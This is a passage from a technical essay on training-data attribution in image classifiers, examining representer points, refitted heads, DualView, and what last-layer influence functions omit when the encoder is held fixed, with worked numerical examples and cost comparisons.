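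A strong penalty has the opposite effect. It shrinks the weights towards zero, so each example's error stays close to its initial value and its coefficient depends on little except the label. A softmax head with a very large λ gives every class almost the same probability, so all training chameleons get nearly the same coefficient and only the similarity fᵢ · f′ separates them. The shares then come close to removal effects, because the penalty outweighs the rest of the Hessian and the examples hardly interact. At μ = 10, removing A, B or C lowers the prediction by 0.076, 0.008 and 0.077, which is not far from the representer values. But the model is then of little use, since it predicts 0.17 where the training label is 1.

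Between these extremes, the coefficients vary a great deal across training examples, and they don't depend on the test example. The images that the network fits badly have the largest coefficients, so, as with gradient-based scores, the same few can top the list for many test images. In a set of animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues found that the same four training images were among the strongest opponents for all 12 antelopes that the network mistook for deer. They took this to explain the mistakes, because the four images contain antelopes but are labeled as other animals. That is plausible, but the network also fits images with confusing labels badly, and their large coefficients would place them high on the list for many antelopes, whether or not the network had classified those antelopes correctly. Comparing these lists with those for correctly classified antelopes would help show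 whether the four images explain the mistakes.

### Refitting a network that had no penalty

Many training recipes already include an L2 penalty, called weight decay, and the theorem then applies once the head has converged. If a network was trained without the penalty, its weights may not satisfy the equation in step 3. Retraining with the penalty on the labels might lead to a different stationary point, and the resulting shares would then explain a network that behaves differently from the original.

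Yeh and colleagues deal with this by training a new head to imitate the old one. They freeze the encoder, start from the original weights and minimise

(1/n) Σ CE(pᵢ, softmax(W fᵢ)) + λ‖W‖²,

where pᵢ is the vector of probabilities that the original network gives to training example i, and CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when the two vectors of probabilities agree. With the encoder frozen this problem is convex. A smaller λ lets the new head follow the original more closely but makes convergence slower. They tested the procedure on a VGG-16 network, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, which somebody had already trained on CIFAR-10. With λ = 0.001, the softmax outputs rebuilt from the representer sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual outputs, on training and test images alike.

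Most of the plotted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so a refitted head can reach a high correlation mostly by matching the original's confident predictions. The check still supports the claim that the refitted head computes nearly the same function as the original. It can't show that the coefficients describe how the original network came to compute that function, because many training histories lead to the same outputs.

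The formula for the coefficients makes this plain. Applied to the refit, the theorem gives

αᵢ = (pᵢ − qᵢ)/(2λn),

where qᵢ is the refitted head's vector of probabilities for example i. The training label has dropped out. The coefficient measures how far the penalty has pulled the new head away from the old one on that image, which is not something that happened during the original training. Suppose that the training set contains a dog with the label "fish", and that the network nevertheless classifies it as a dog with a probability of 0.95. Every training step on this image pushed the network towards "fish". If the refitted head gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, the image gets a positive coefficient for "dog" and appears as a proponent of that class.

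The refit doesn't need the original training images. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, treat it as a general problem of projecting a function onto a set of examples, which they note need not be the training examples. An analyst could run the refit on photographs taken last week, and the new head might match the old one very well. Each photograph would then get a representer value for a prediction it had no part in producing.

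The outputs also don't determine the coefficients uniquely. In the three-point model, adding 0.5 to the coefficients of A and B and subtracting 0.5 from C's gives 0.75, −0.25 and 0. These produce the same weights, and so the same prediction for every possible input, but C's share goes from the largest to zero. Tsai and colleagues prove that, in general, such changes to the coefficients leave the fitted function unchanged. For ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and 1.28 million training photographs, there are more than 1.2 million independent ways to shift the coefficients of one class without changing the head. The penalised loss selects one of these sets of coefficients, so the choice of loss and λ determines which images appear to matter, and the analyst makes that choice when the network's own training included neither.

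The difference affects how one classifies the method. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists representer points as post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model after training. The refit fits that description in leaving the original model unchanged, but the exact decomposition applies to the refitted copy's predictions.

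### Changing the coefficients

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, object that the refitted network does not match the original one. Their method uses the trained weights without refitting. As in the derivation of influence functions, it uses the inverse Hessian to find the weight change that would bring a leftover gradient G to about zero, Δ = −H⁻¹G. Because G is an average over the training examples, Δ splits into one term per example, and these terms give the new coefficients. The score is still a coefficient times fᵢ · f′, but the coefficient depends less on how badly the network fits the example, so the same images are less likely to top every list for a class. However, the method requires the inverse Hessian, which the original theorem avoided. DEEL's open-source implementation, *Representer Point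 Selection*, groups it with other methods that compute inverse-Hessian-vector products.

It is less clear how serious the disagreement is in practice. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) compared penalised heads with the originals for three image networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of animal photographs. For representer points, the similarity of the weights, logits and predicted classes was high overall. On these networks, at least, the more serious doubt is about what the coefficients mean, and a closer match between the outputs doesn't remove it.

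Tsai and colleagues look for better coefficients in the course of training. They begin by asking what any attribution score ought to satisfy, and state several axioms. One says that a training example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other. Another says that if example i has no effect on j, then j has none on i, provided that each affects itself. Together with conditions on continuity and on longer cycles of examples, these force every score into the form

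αᵢ K(xᵢ, x′),

where αᵢ depends only on the training example and K is a kernel, a measure of similarity that behaves like a dot product. They call scores of this form generalized representers. For representer points, K is the dot product of last-layer features.

Another axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the prediction. This requirement distinguishes a decomposition from a set of removal effects. In the three-point model, the actual removal effects also have the product form, with similarity measured through the inverse Hessian, but they add up to 0.55 instead of 0.75. The axiom about self-effects is also open to doubt when the encoder learns from the same data. Deleting an easy image might leave the prediction for that image unchanged, because many others resemble it, but still alter the features enough to change the prediction for a harder case.

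The product form leaves room for different choices of αᵢ. Tsai and colleagues compare three:

- The surrogate derivative comes from the penalised refit, as in the original representer points.
- The target derivative is the trained network's own loss derivative, with the sign reversed, and needs no refit.
- Tracking adds up the loss derivatives from every training step that used the example, each multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size.

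Like TracIn, tracking keeps the large errors that an example had early in training, which the other two coefficients miss.

Tsai and colleagues tested these choices with DEL−, the rise in a prediction's score after retraining without the examples ranked as lowering it most. The image models were small convolutional networks, each separating two classes of about 6,000 training images each. The tests deleted up to 10 per cent of the training set in steps of 2 per cent. Replacing the original representer coefficients with tracked ones, while keeping the same last-layer similarity, increased the average rise from 2.51 to 3.44 on MNIST and from 1.65 to 2.26 on CIFAR-10, where deleting random examples gave −0.50 and 0.14. On two text datasets, it increased from 0.37 to 1.34 and from 0.86 to 2.14. Some of the weakness of representer points therefore comes from their coefficients, and an analyst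 can reduce it using only the last layer's features.

In the practical version, the improvement removes the property that gave the method its name. The terms no longer add up to the logit, because tracking combines errors from throughout training with features from the final network. TracIn instead pairs each checkpoint's errors with the same checkpoint's features.

The original theorem also covers only the L2 penalty. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* extends it to other penalties, including the L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and tends to set many of them to zero. Each term in the sum still combines a coefficient for the training example with its similarity to the test example, but each penalty requires its own measure of similarity. The extension is intended more for models with many parameters relative to the amount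 of data, such as recommender systems, than for the head of an image classifier.

### Fewer examples, and the pixels that link them

A representer explanation usually shows the three or four training images with the largest values. These may account for very little of the logit, because errors under a softmax head never reach exactly zero, so every training image keeps a nonzero coefficient. Yolcu and colleagues tested this by keeping only the largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero. On the MNIST and animal networks, even the mildest cut they tried left a head that no longer matched the original well. The cuts did less damage on CIFAR-10.

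Their own method, DualView, avoids the problem by fitting a support vector machine (SVM) to the features as the head. An SVM is a linear classifier, trained here to score the correct class at least 1 higher than every other class. Training examples that clear this margin have no loss and a coefficient of exactly zero. An example that falls short has a coefficient of +C for its own class and −C for the strongest rival class, where C sets the weight of the losses relative to the penalty. Examples exactly on the margin get values in between. At the sparsest setting tested on the animal photographs, 0.1 per cent of the training images accounted for nearly all of the score.

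Some theory supports the choice of an SVM. Yolcu and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss drives a network towards a solution with the largest margin. One condition is that the network can classify all the training data correctly. This is a reason to expect an SVM to resemble the head of a network trained for a long time without a penalty. No such reason applies to a refit with an arbitrary λ. But both methods keep the encoder fixed, and the SVM's coefficients are still those of a new head.

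In 2025 Yolcu and colleagues extended the work as DualXDA and added a theorem that seems to close the gap between shares and effects. According to the theorem, an example's share of the SVM's score equals the rate at which the score falls as the example gets less weight, unless the example lies exactly on the margin. They reason that the SVM's loss is piecewise linear, so all the curvature comes from the penalty, the Hessian is the identity matrix, and examples don't interact.

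That reasoning needs a stronger condition than the theorem states, because no other example may lie on the margin either. Take a two-class SVM with a single weight w and two training examples, both with the label +1, whose features are 1 and 0.5. Training minimises

½w² + max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 − 0.5w),

and the minimum is at w = 1. The example with feature 0.5 falls short of the margin and has a coefficient of 1, while the other lies exactly on the margin and has a coefficient of 0.5. For a test feature of 1, each contributes 0.5 to the score. Removing the example with feature 0.5 leaves w at 1, so the score doesn't change at all. The coefficient of the example on the margin simply rises from 0.5 to 1 to make up the difference. SVMs usually have some examples on the margin, so the shares in DualView need the same caution as the original representer values.

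DualXDA also uses the fact that the training examples' scores sum to the prediction. Yeh and colleagues had already pointed out that differentiating both sides of the theorem with respect to the test image's pixels splits a sensitivity map, which marks the pixels that most affect a logit, into one map per training example. DualXDA does something similar with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. For each pair of test and training images, it produces two heat maps, one per image, showing which parts of that image account for the pair's score.

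Yolcu and colleagues checked these maps on a handwritten 2. In the heat maps, much of the relevance of the three highest-scoring training images came from the arc at the top of the digit, and much less of it did for the next two. When they erased the arc from the test image, the three scores fell by about 67 per cent on average and the other two by about 51 per cent. Erasing the base instead reduced the three scores by about 60 per cent and the other two by about 70 per cent. The maps were therefore correct about which strokes made the images similar as inputs to the head. This tests only the similarity term, because the test image was changed and the training set was not.

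## What the mathematics says is left out when the encoder is held fixed

When an encoder and a head are trained together, each training image changes both, but every last-layer score leaves out the change to the encoder. For influence functions, algebra gives an exact expression for the missing part, which can be larger than the last-layer score and can have the opposite sign. Adding it back may not improve the score, because full-network influence functions rely on assumptions that deep networks violate but that a head on its own can nearly meet.

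### Splitting the score in two

List the head's parameters before the encoder's. The Hessian of the training loss then falls into four blocks,

H = [A, B; Bᵀ, C],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Block A holds the second derivatives for pairs of head weights, so it is the head Hessian derived earlier, and C holds those for pairs of encoder parameters. The cross block B holds the mixed derivatives, which give the rate at which the gradient on the head changes as the encoder moves. A training example's gradient splits in the same way into a head part g and an encoder part v, and the test example's into g′ and v′.

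Leaving aside the factor 1/n, deleting the training example moves the parameters by H⁻¹ times its gradient. Call the head's movement Δₕ and the encoder's Δₑ. They satisfy two equations,

AΔₕ + BΔₑ = g and BᵀΔₕ + CΔₑ = v,

and the score follows in four steps:

1. The first equation gives the head's movement in terms of the encoder's, Δₕ = A⁻¹(g − BΔₑ).
2. Substituting this into the second equation gives (C − BᵀA⁻¹B)Δₑ = v − BᵀA⁻¹g.
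3. Writing S for C − BᵀA⁻¹B, the encoder's movement is Δₑ = S⁻¹(v − BᵀA⁻¹g).
4. The estimated change in test loss is g′ᵀΔₕ + v′ᵀΔₑ. Inserting both movements and collecting terms gives

full score = g′ᵀA⁻¹g + (v′ − BᵀA⁻¹g′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − BᵀA⁻¹g).

The term g′ᵀA⁻¹g is the last-layer score, and everything after the plus sign is missing from it.

The missing term is easier to understand if the head is treated as moving before the encoder. After the deletion, the head would move by A⁻¹g, which would change the gradient on the encoder by BᵀA⁻¹g. The vector v − BᵀA⁻¹g is the negative of the gradient that remains on the encoder. If it is zero, the encoder does not move and the last-layer score is complete. The matrix S is the curvature of the training loss along the encoder's parameters when the head readjusts as they change. This curvature is never greater than C, because readjusting the head can only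 lower the loss. The bracket for the test example is the rate at which the test loss changes as the encoder moves and the head follows.

TracIn splits more simply. At each checkpoint, the dot product over all parameters is g·g′ + v·v′, with no cross block, so the last-layer version omits v·v′.

By the chain rule, the encoder part of the gradient is v = JᵀWᵀ(p − y), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the encoder's parameters. If the network fits an image perfectly at the end of training, p − y is zero, so v and g are both zero, and restoring the missing term doesn't recover the image's effect on the encoder earlier in training. The term can still separate the two chameleon images that differ only in background, because their J may differ, and so may v and the full score.

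### What the missing term can do to a score

For self-influence, the training and test examples are the same, so the two brackets are the same vector r and the missing term is rᵀS⁻¹r. If H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, then S is too. The missing term therefore can't be negative, so last-layer self-influence never exceeds full self-influence. The same holds for a Gauss–Newton matrix with damping if both scores use the same λ. The size of the missing term varies between images, so the two scores may still rank images differently in a search for wrong labels.

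The missing term can be positive or negative when the two examples differ. This can happen even in the smallest possible network, which has one head parameter and one encoder parameter. Let A = 2, B = 1 and C = 1, so that S = 1 − ½ = 0.5, and let the test example have g′ = v′ = 1. The table gives the scores of four training examples, all with g = 1.

| Encoder gradient v | Remaining pull, v − 0.5 | Last-layer score | Missing term | Full score |
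|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

All four examples are equally strong proponents by the last-layer score. By the full score, the example with v = −1 is an opponent, equal in strength to the proponent with v = 1. The example with v = 0 has no encoder gradient, yet deleting it still moves the encoder, because it moves the head, which in turn moves the encoder. The full score in this network equals v regardless of g, since H⁻¹ times the test gradient is (0, 1), whereas the last-layer score depends only on g.

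The example proves that a reversal can occur even when all the theory's assumptions hold, but its numbers were chosen to produce one. A real encoder has millions of parameters, whose contributions may partly cancel. Only retraining experiments can measure how much the omission matters in trained classifiers.

### When the head alone would be enough

Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023), in *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization*, worked out when an analyst may drop the missing term. They focused on recommendation and language systems, where dropping it greatly reduces the computation. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters has a Hessian with quadrillions of entries, whereas its classifier may have only thousands of parameters.

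Their theorem describes the Hessian by its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, that is, by a set of perpendicular directions and the curvature along each. It puts as many eigenvectors in one group as the head has parameters, and the rest in another. The ratio of the two scores is then

last-layer score / full score = g′ᵀ(QᵀΛQ + T₁)⁻¹g / (g′ᵀQᵀΛ⁻¹Qg + T₂).

Here Q contains the head coordinates of the first group's eigenvectors, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. T₁ is βᵀΛₑβ, where β contains the head coordinates of the other eigenvectors and Λₑ contains their eigenvalues. T₂ is what the other eigenvectors and the encoder gradients add to the full score. The ratio is close to 1 if the first group has by far the largest inverse eigenvalues and its eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the head. This means the flattest directions of the whole network have to belong to the head, and the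 encoder has to be curved sharply enough that a deletion hardly moves it. In terms of the blocks, B must be close to zero and v′ᵀC⁻¹v must be small.

The formula is an identity and holds for any positive definite Hessian. The claim that dominance makes T₁ and T₂ negligible is only qualitative, and the two requirements conflict. A sharply curved encoder shrinks T₂ but also has large eigenvalues in Λₑ, which magnify any overlap β in T₁. With A = 1, B = 5 and C = 100, the inverse eigenvalues are 1.34 and 0.01, and the flat eigenvector has 99.7 per cent of its squared length in the head, which looks like overwhelming dominance. Yet when all four gradient parts equal 1, the last-layer score is 1 and the full score is 1.21. In the earlier example, where the sign reversed, the flattest direction had 72 per cent of its squared length in the encoder.

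Kounavis and colleagues state that their score does not measure how the parameters or loss would change if a training point were absent, because the classifier learned together with the rest of the system rather than from a fixed set of features. They offer the score as a lightweight approximation to the full influence function and report no experiments.

A further theorem in the same paper depends on an untested condition that can't hold. The theorem is that, for a two-class linear head with non-negative features, training examples with the test example's label always help and the others always harm, provided that the inverse head Hessian has almost no negative entries. With non-negative features and a constant term, no entry of the head Hessian is negative, and the constant's row is positive for every feature that is ever active. The product of the Hessian and its inverse must have zeros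 off the diagonal, so each column of the inverse needs negative entries to balance its positive ones. Koh and Liang's network is a real counterexample to the theorem's conclusion, because training examples of dogs helped it recognise a fish.

### Where trained networks are flat

The theorem's condition is about which part of the network is flattest, so it can be compared with measurements of curvature in different layers.

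In *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020) computed the eigenvalues of each layer's block of the Hessian for several image classifiers, including VGG-11 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Earlier work had found that a whole network's Hessian has a bulk of eigenvalues and a few large outliers, about as many as there are classes. Sankar and colleagues found the same number of outliers in almost every layer's block. Middle layers had the eigenvalues most like the whole network's.

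Like the encoder, the head therefore has a few sharp directions and many flatter ones, but it is much smaller. For ten classes, ResNet-18's head has about 5,000 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters, so the encoder has far more of the flatter directions. Those that are exactly flat in the Gauss–Newton matrix can be ignored, because moving along them changes no training image's probabilities, so no training gradient points along them. Many nearly flat directions remain, and these measurements don't suggest that most of them lie in the head.

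The theorem also requires eigenvectors that belong clearly to one part of the network. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) measured how heavily the eigenvectors load on each layer of small networks with two hidden layers, after adjusting for layer size. The output layer had the largest loadings throughout training on an easy classification problem, but only at the start on a hard one, where all three layers contributed almost equally by the end. If loadings per parameter are equal and the encoder has most of the parameters, most of an eigenvector's length lies in the encoder.

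Neither study measured the cross block. For the Gauss–Newton matrix its formula is

B = (1/n) Σ JₕᵀMJₑ,

where Jₕ and Jₑ are the derivatives of an example's logits with respect to the head and the encoder, and M = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the curvature of its loss with respect to those logits. The cross block is large when changes to the head and changes to the encoder move the logits in similar ways. That is easy to arrange in a classifier. The score for "African chameleon" rises if the chameleon row of W moves towards the photograph's features, and also if the encoder moves those features towards the row. The exact Hessian has another term in B, proportional to the errors, because each logit is a product of head weights and features. The Gauss–Newton approximation drops this term, although it leaves the head block A unchanged.

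Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested how ignoring the cross blocks affects attribution. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, which let them compute the exact Hessian. They then replaced it step by step with cruder approximations and measured the LDS of each, using about 5,000 retrained networks per setting. In networks 16 units wide, the step that removed all the blocks linking different layers caused 9 per cent of the total fall in LDS at a depth of one, 25 per cent at four and 26 per cent at eight. The curvature linking different layers also grew strongly with depth.

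These percentages are shares of a total that changes between settings, so they don't measure the size of the loss. They also depend on width. In networks of depth one with 32 to 128 units, the same step accounted for 25 to 47 per cent. The approximation in this experiment still gave every layer its own block, whereas last-layer attribution discards the encoder's block too. Still, the result fairly clearly shows that the cross blocks contain information that attribution uses, even in networks this small.

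Some theory suggests that the off-diagonal blocks can be small. As Hong and colleagues recount, analyses of networks with one hidden layer found that cross-entropy training multiplies the links between units by p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. Later work showed that, at random initialisation, the off-diagonal blocks become small relative to the diagonal ones as the number of classes grows. The confidence argument seems weak here, because M multiplies every block of the Gauss–Newton matrix and so shrinks A and C as well. The argument about the number of classes is more promising for an ImageNet network, but it concerns untrained and shallow models. Even if the cross block were exactly zero, the last-layer score would still omit v′ᵀC⁻¹v.

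None of these studies computed T₁ and T₂ for an image classifier. Together, they suggest that the theorem's condition is unlikely to hold for a deep network trained end to end, and there is no evidence that it does.

### The full score is an estimate too

The missing term is missing relative to the full influence function. If that function were an accurate guide to retraining, the case against the last layer would be simple. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided its disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

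- **Warm start.** Influence functions describe a small move from the trained parameters, whereas retraining starts from the beginning and may end at a different minimum.
- **Proximity.** Damping acts like a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, some of the change after a deletion comes merely from training for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
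- **Solver error.** For a large network, the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient is itself an approximation.

Each part of the disagreement was measured as a difference between network outputs, on tasks ranging from small tables of data to image classification and language modelling. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. Linearisation and solver error were usually at least ten times smaller. For a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, all five parts were small. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.999 for this model and 0.03 for a network with two hidden layers.

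Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are a good approximation to a different quantity, which they define and call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing it involves training the finished network further to raise its loss on the deleted example, while penalising changes to its parameters and to its predictions on the training set. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with three versions of the ground truth for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

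| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations with retraining are poor, but they probably overstate the failure. The experiment deleted only 20 random training examples, one at a time, and correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance with so few points. Hong and colleagues cite later work that attributes much of the leave-one-out error to random variation between training runs.

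The agreement with the PBRF also needs some caution, because Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF's objective was tailored to resemble influence functions. They derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss or a finished training run, by expanding the loss around whatever parameters the network has. Their derivation includes a term that the usual formula drops, for the movement that further training would cause anyway. They compared the usual scores with ordinary further training, averaged over 100 random orderings of the data. On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, agreement was low for every method tested, and they concede that the scores may not resemble further training there at all. So full-network influence on an image classifier may be a weak guide even to the finished model's sensitivity, which is easier to predict than the effect of retraining.

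An L2-penalised head on fixed features avoids several of these problems. Its loss has a single minimum, so there is no warm-start gap. There is also no proximity gap if λ is the penalty used in training and the analyst adds no damping. Training the head to convergence takes little computation and removes most of the non-convergence gap. If the head is small enough, its Hessian can be inverted directly, which avoids solver error. The remaining error comes from linearisation. Under these conditions the total gap can be small, as in Bae and colleagues' logistic regressions.

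But all of this concerns retraining only the head. If the encoder and head were trained together, last-layer attribution has another error beyond the five listed, because it omits the change that deleting the training data would have made to the encoder. The convexity of the head makes the calculation precise but does not reduce this error.

Restoring the missing term is also risky, because it requires S⁻¹. The Hessians that Hong and colleagues computed were typically singular or close to it, even in their tiny networks, and instead of damping they discarded every eigenvalue below 0.0001 in magnitude. Near-flat directions of S get enormous weight unless the inverse is damped, and then the choice of λ determines how much they count. As λ grows, the missing term approaches v·v′/λ, which is what last-layer TracIn omits at a single checkpoint, up to a constant. The choice is therefore between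 a stable score that ignores the encoder and a score that includes it through the least reliable part of the calculation, and the algebra doesn't establish which is closer to the truth for a given network.

### Encoders that never saw the data

If the encoder was frozen before the head's training data arrived, Δₑ is zero by construction and the influence function is exactly g′ᵀA⁻¹g. The full formula would be wrong here because it would include an effect of the example on the encoder's parameters, which were not being trained.

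*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for deleting a person's data from a model, with a guarantee that an outsider could hardly tell the result from a model that never had the data. If the feature extractor was trained on public data and stays fixed, only the linear head needs to be updated. The method does this with one Newton step, which is the influence-function update with the Hessian computed on the remaining examples. For least squares, the step gives exactly the retrained model because the loss is quadratic. The same correction to the Hessian turned the influence estimates into the actual effects in the three-point model.

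For logistic regression, the step leaves a small error. Guo and colleagues bound the remaining gradient by 4γc²/(λ²(n − 1)), where c limits the size of one example's gradient, γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss changes, λ is the strength of the penalty, and n is the number of training examples. The bound shrinks as the training set grows and rises steeply as the penalty weakens. Guo and colleagues say it may be too loose for small datasets and give a tighter bound that depends on the data.

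A head with about as many features as training examples is a harder case. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) tested penalised logistic regressions with this ratio and found that the parameter error after one Newton step fell only with the square root of the number of features, as examples and features grew together. Koh and Liang's dog and fish classifier, with 1,800 images and some 2,000 features, is in this range. Using only the last layer adds no error there, but a first-order estimate could still be noticeably off. The problem is small enough that retraining the head to check takes little work.

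The images that trained the encoder remain invisible to a last-layer score. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, derived what their effect would be. Suppose that deleting a pretraining image and repeating the pretraining would move the encoder by δ, which an influence function on the pretraining loss can estimate. After the head has been refitted on its own data, the test loss changes by

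(v′ − BᵀA⁻¹g′)ᵀδ,

with A and B computed on the head's training set. This is the test example's bracket from the missing term. In the network with A = 2 and B = 1, the bracket is 0.5 when v′ = g′ = 1, so a movement of δ = 0.1 raises the test loss by 0.05. Without refitting the head it would rise by 0.1, so the new head absorbs half the damage.

Some images may be in both the pretraining set and the set used to train the last layer, as was probably true of Koh and Liang's. To first order, the effect of deleting such an image from both sets is the last-layer score, scaled by 1/n, plus the pretraining term, which the last-layer score omits.

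Chen and colleagues report that their estimates correlated well with the actual effects of deleting pretraining data. They found these effects depend strongly on how similar the pretraining and second-stage tasks are and on how much data the second stage uses. Their formula needs a further assumption when the second stage also trains the encoder. If that stage's loss had a single minimum, the starting point would not matter and the pretraining data would have no influence. They therefore add a weak penalty that ties the final encoder to the pretrained one.

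*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the approach to language models, again with a penalty of this kind. There the link also solves a second problem, which arises when the fine-tuned model produces a different kind of output from the pretrained one, such as a class label instead of the next word. The gradient of the pretraining loss is then undefined at the fine-tuned parameters.

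## Cost and numerical stability: measurements and present alternatives

The computation saved by using only the last layer depends on the number of classes. For most image classifiers, newer methods have made scores for the whole network practical to compute.

### The size of the Hessian

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. The table applies this to ResNet-50, assuming one bias term per row of the head and four bytes per entry.

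| Parameters covered | Number of parameters | Hessian entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 25.6 million | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 petabytes |
| Head with 1,000 classes | 2,049,000 | 4.2 × 10¹² | 17 terabytes |
| Head with 10 classes | 20,490 | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 1.7 gigabytes |

The ten-class matrix fits on a single graphics processor. The 1,000-class matrix is 10,000 times larger, and inverting it takes a million times more work, because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters. So with many classes, the analyst still has to approximate the Hessian even when the encoder is fixed. Approximating the ImageNet head's Hessian with a single Kronecker product reduces it to two matrices, with 1,000 and 2,049 rows, which together have 5.2 million entries and take up 21 megabytes.

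Restricting the analysis to the last layer more reliably reduces the storage and computation needed for gradients. Storing the full gradient of ResNet-50's loss for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs would take about 131 terabytes. For the last layer, the analyst can instead store each photograph's error and feature vectors, which together contain 3,048 numbers, and the whole dataset takes 16 gigabytes. A forward pass, the ordinary computation of a prediction, produces both vectors, so the analyst doesn't have to propagate derivatives back through the encoder. Last-layer TracIn at a single checkpoint requires only these vectors.

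### What the 2018 timings compare

In 2018, Yeh and colleagues compared the speed of influence functions and representer points on 50 random test images from each of two datasets. For each test image, they timed how long each method took to score every training image.

| Dataset | Influence functions, per test image | Representer points, one-off fit | Representer points, per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
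| CIFAR-10 | 267 s | 7 s | 0.10 s |
| Animals with Attributes | 173 s | 12 s | 0.19 s |

After the fit, representer points were about 2,700 times faster than influence functions on CIFAR-10 and 900 times faster on the animal photographs. These ratios don't measure the time saved by using only the last layer. When Yeh and colleagues compared the images the two methods chose on the animal dataset, they restricted the influence functions to the last layer too. If they did the same for the timings, the 900-fold difference comes entirely from the method. They don't state which layers the influence functions covered for CIFAR-10, so the choice of layers may account for some of that difference. The CIFAR-10 figure is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 248 seconds.

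Influence functions were slow because each test image required solving a new system of equations through many multiplications by the Hessian. These multiplications alone took longer than the representer method's fitting and scoring combined. Representer coefficients don't depend on the test image, so after the fit, scoring requires only dot products.

On a small head, an analyst can invert the Hessian once and reuse the inverse instead of solving the system again for each test image. The Hessian of a ten-class head takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Once it is inverted, scoring 50,000 training images against a new test image takes about 1.4 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor completes in well under a second. Influence functions therefore need not be much slower than representer points on a small head. With the 50 classes of the animal dataset, the matrix would take up 42 gigabytes,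 which was a more serious obstacle in 2018 than it is now.

### Scores of exactly zero

Yeh and colleagues also found a numerical problem. For each of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, they recorded the largest absolute influence of any training image. It was exactly zero for more than 300 test images, so the method couldn't identify any proponents or opponents for them. For roughly 200 more, it was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸, too small for reliable arithmetic.

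They attribute this to a flat loss. An influence score is a product that includes the test image's error vector, p − y. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999999999, no entry of that vector exceeds 10⁻⁹ in magnitude, and every training image's score shrinks in proportion. Rounding can then turn the scores into zero. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores any probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 as exactly 1, and it can't represent positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵. Yeh and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small network that separated two groups of points by a wide margin. Every training point had an influence of zero, whereas representer values picked out points near the boundary between the groups.

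The influence function would vanish for the same images even if it covered the whole network, because the test image's gradient on the encoder contains the same factor p − y. A score near zero may still be correct, since removing one training image would probably leave such a small loss almost unchanged, but the analyst can no longer rank the training images.

Explaining a different output, such as the logit that representer points use, restores the ranking. An influence function can use the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), whose derivative with respect to that class's logit is 1 however confident the network is. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* uses this output, up to sign, for image classifiers. Changing the output does not remove the penalty on training images with low loss.

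### Curvature for the whole network

Koh and Liang's influence functions never stored the Hessian. They used an iterative method called LiSSA, which rests on the geometric series

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …,

valid when a lies between 0 and 2. The same series holds for a suitably scaled matrix, and each new term requires only one product of the matrix with a vector. Software can compute that product from a small batch of training examples without writing out the matrix, in memory proportional to the number of parameters. The real obstacle was time, since accurate answers often take thousands of iterations, and each test example needs its own run.

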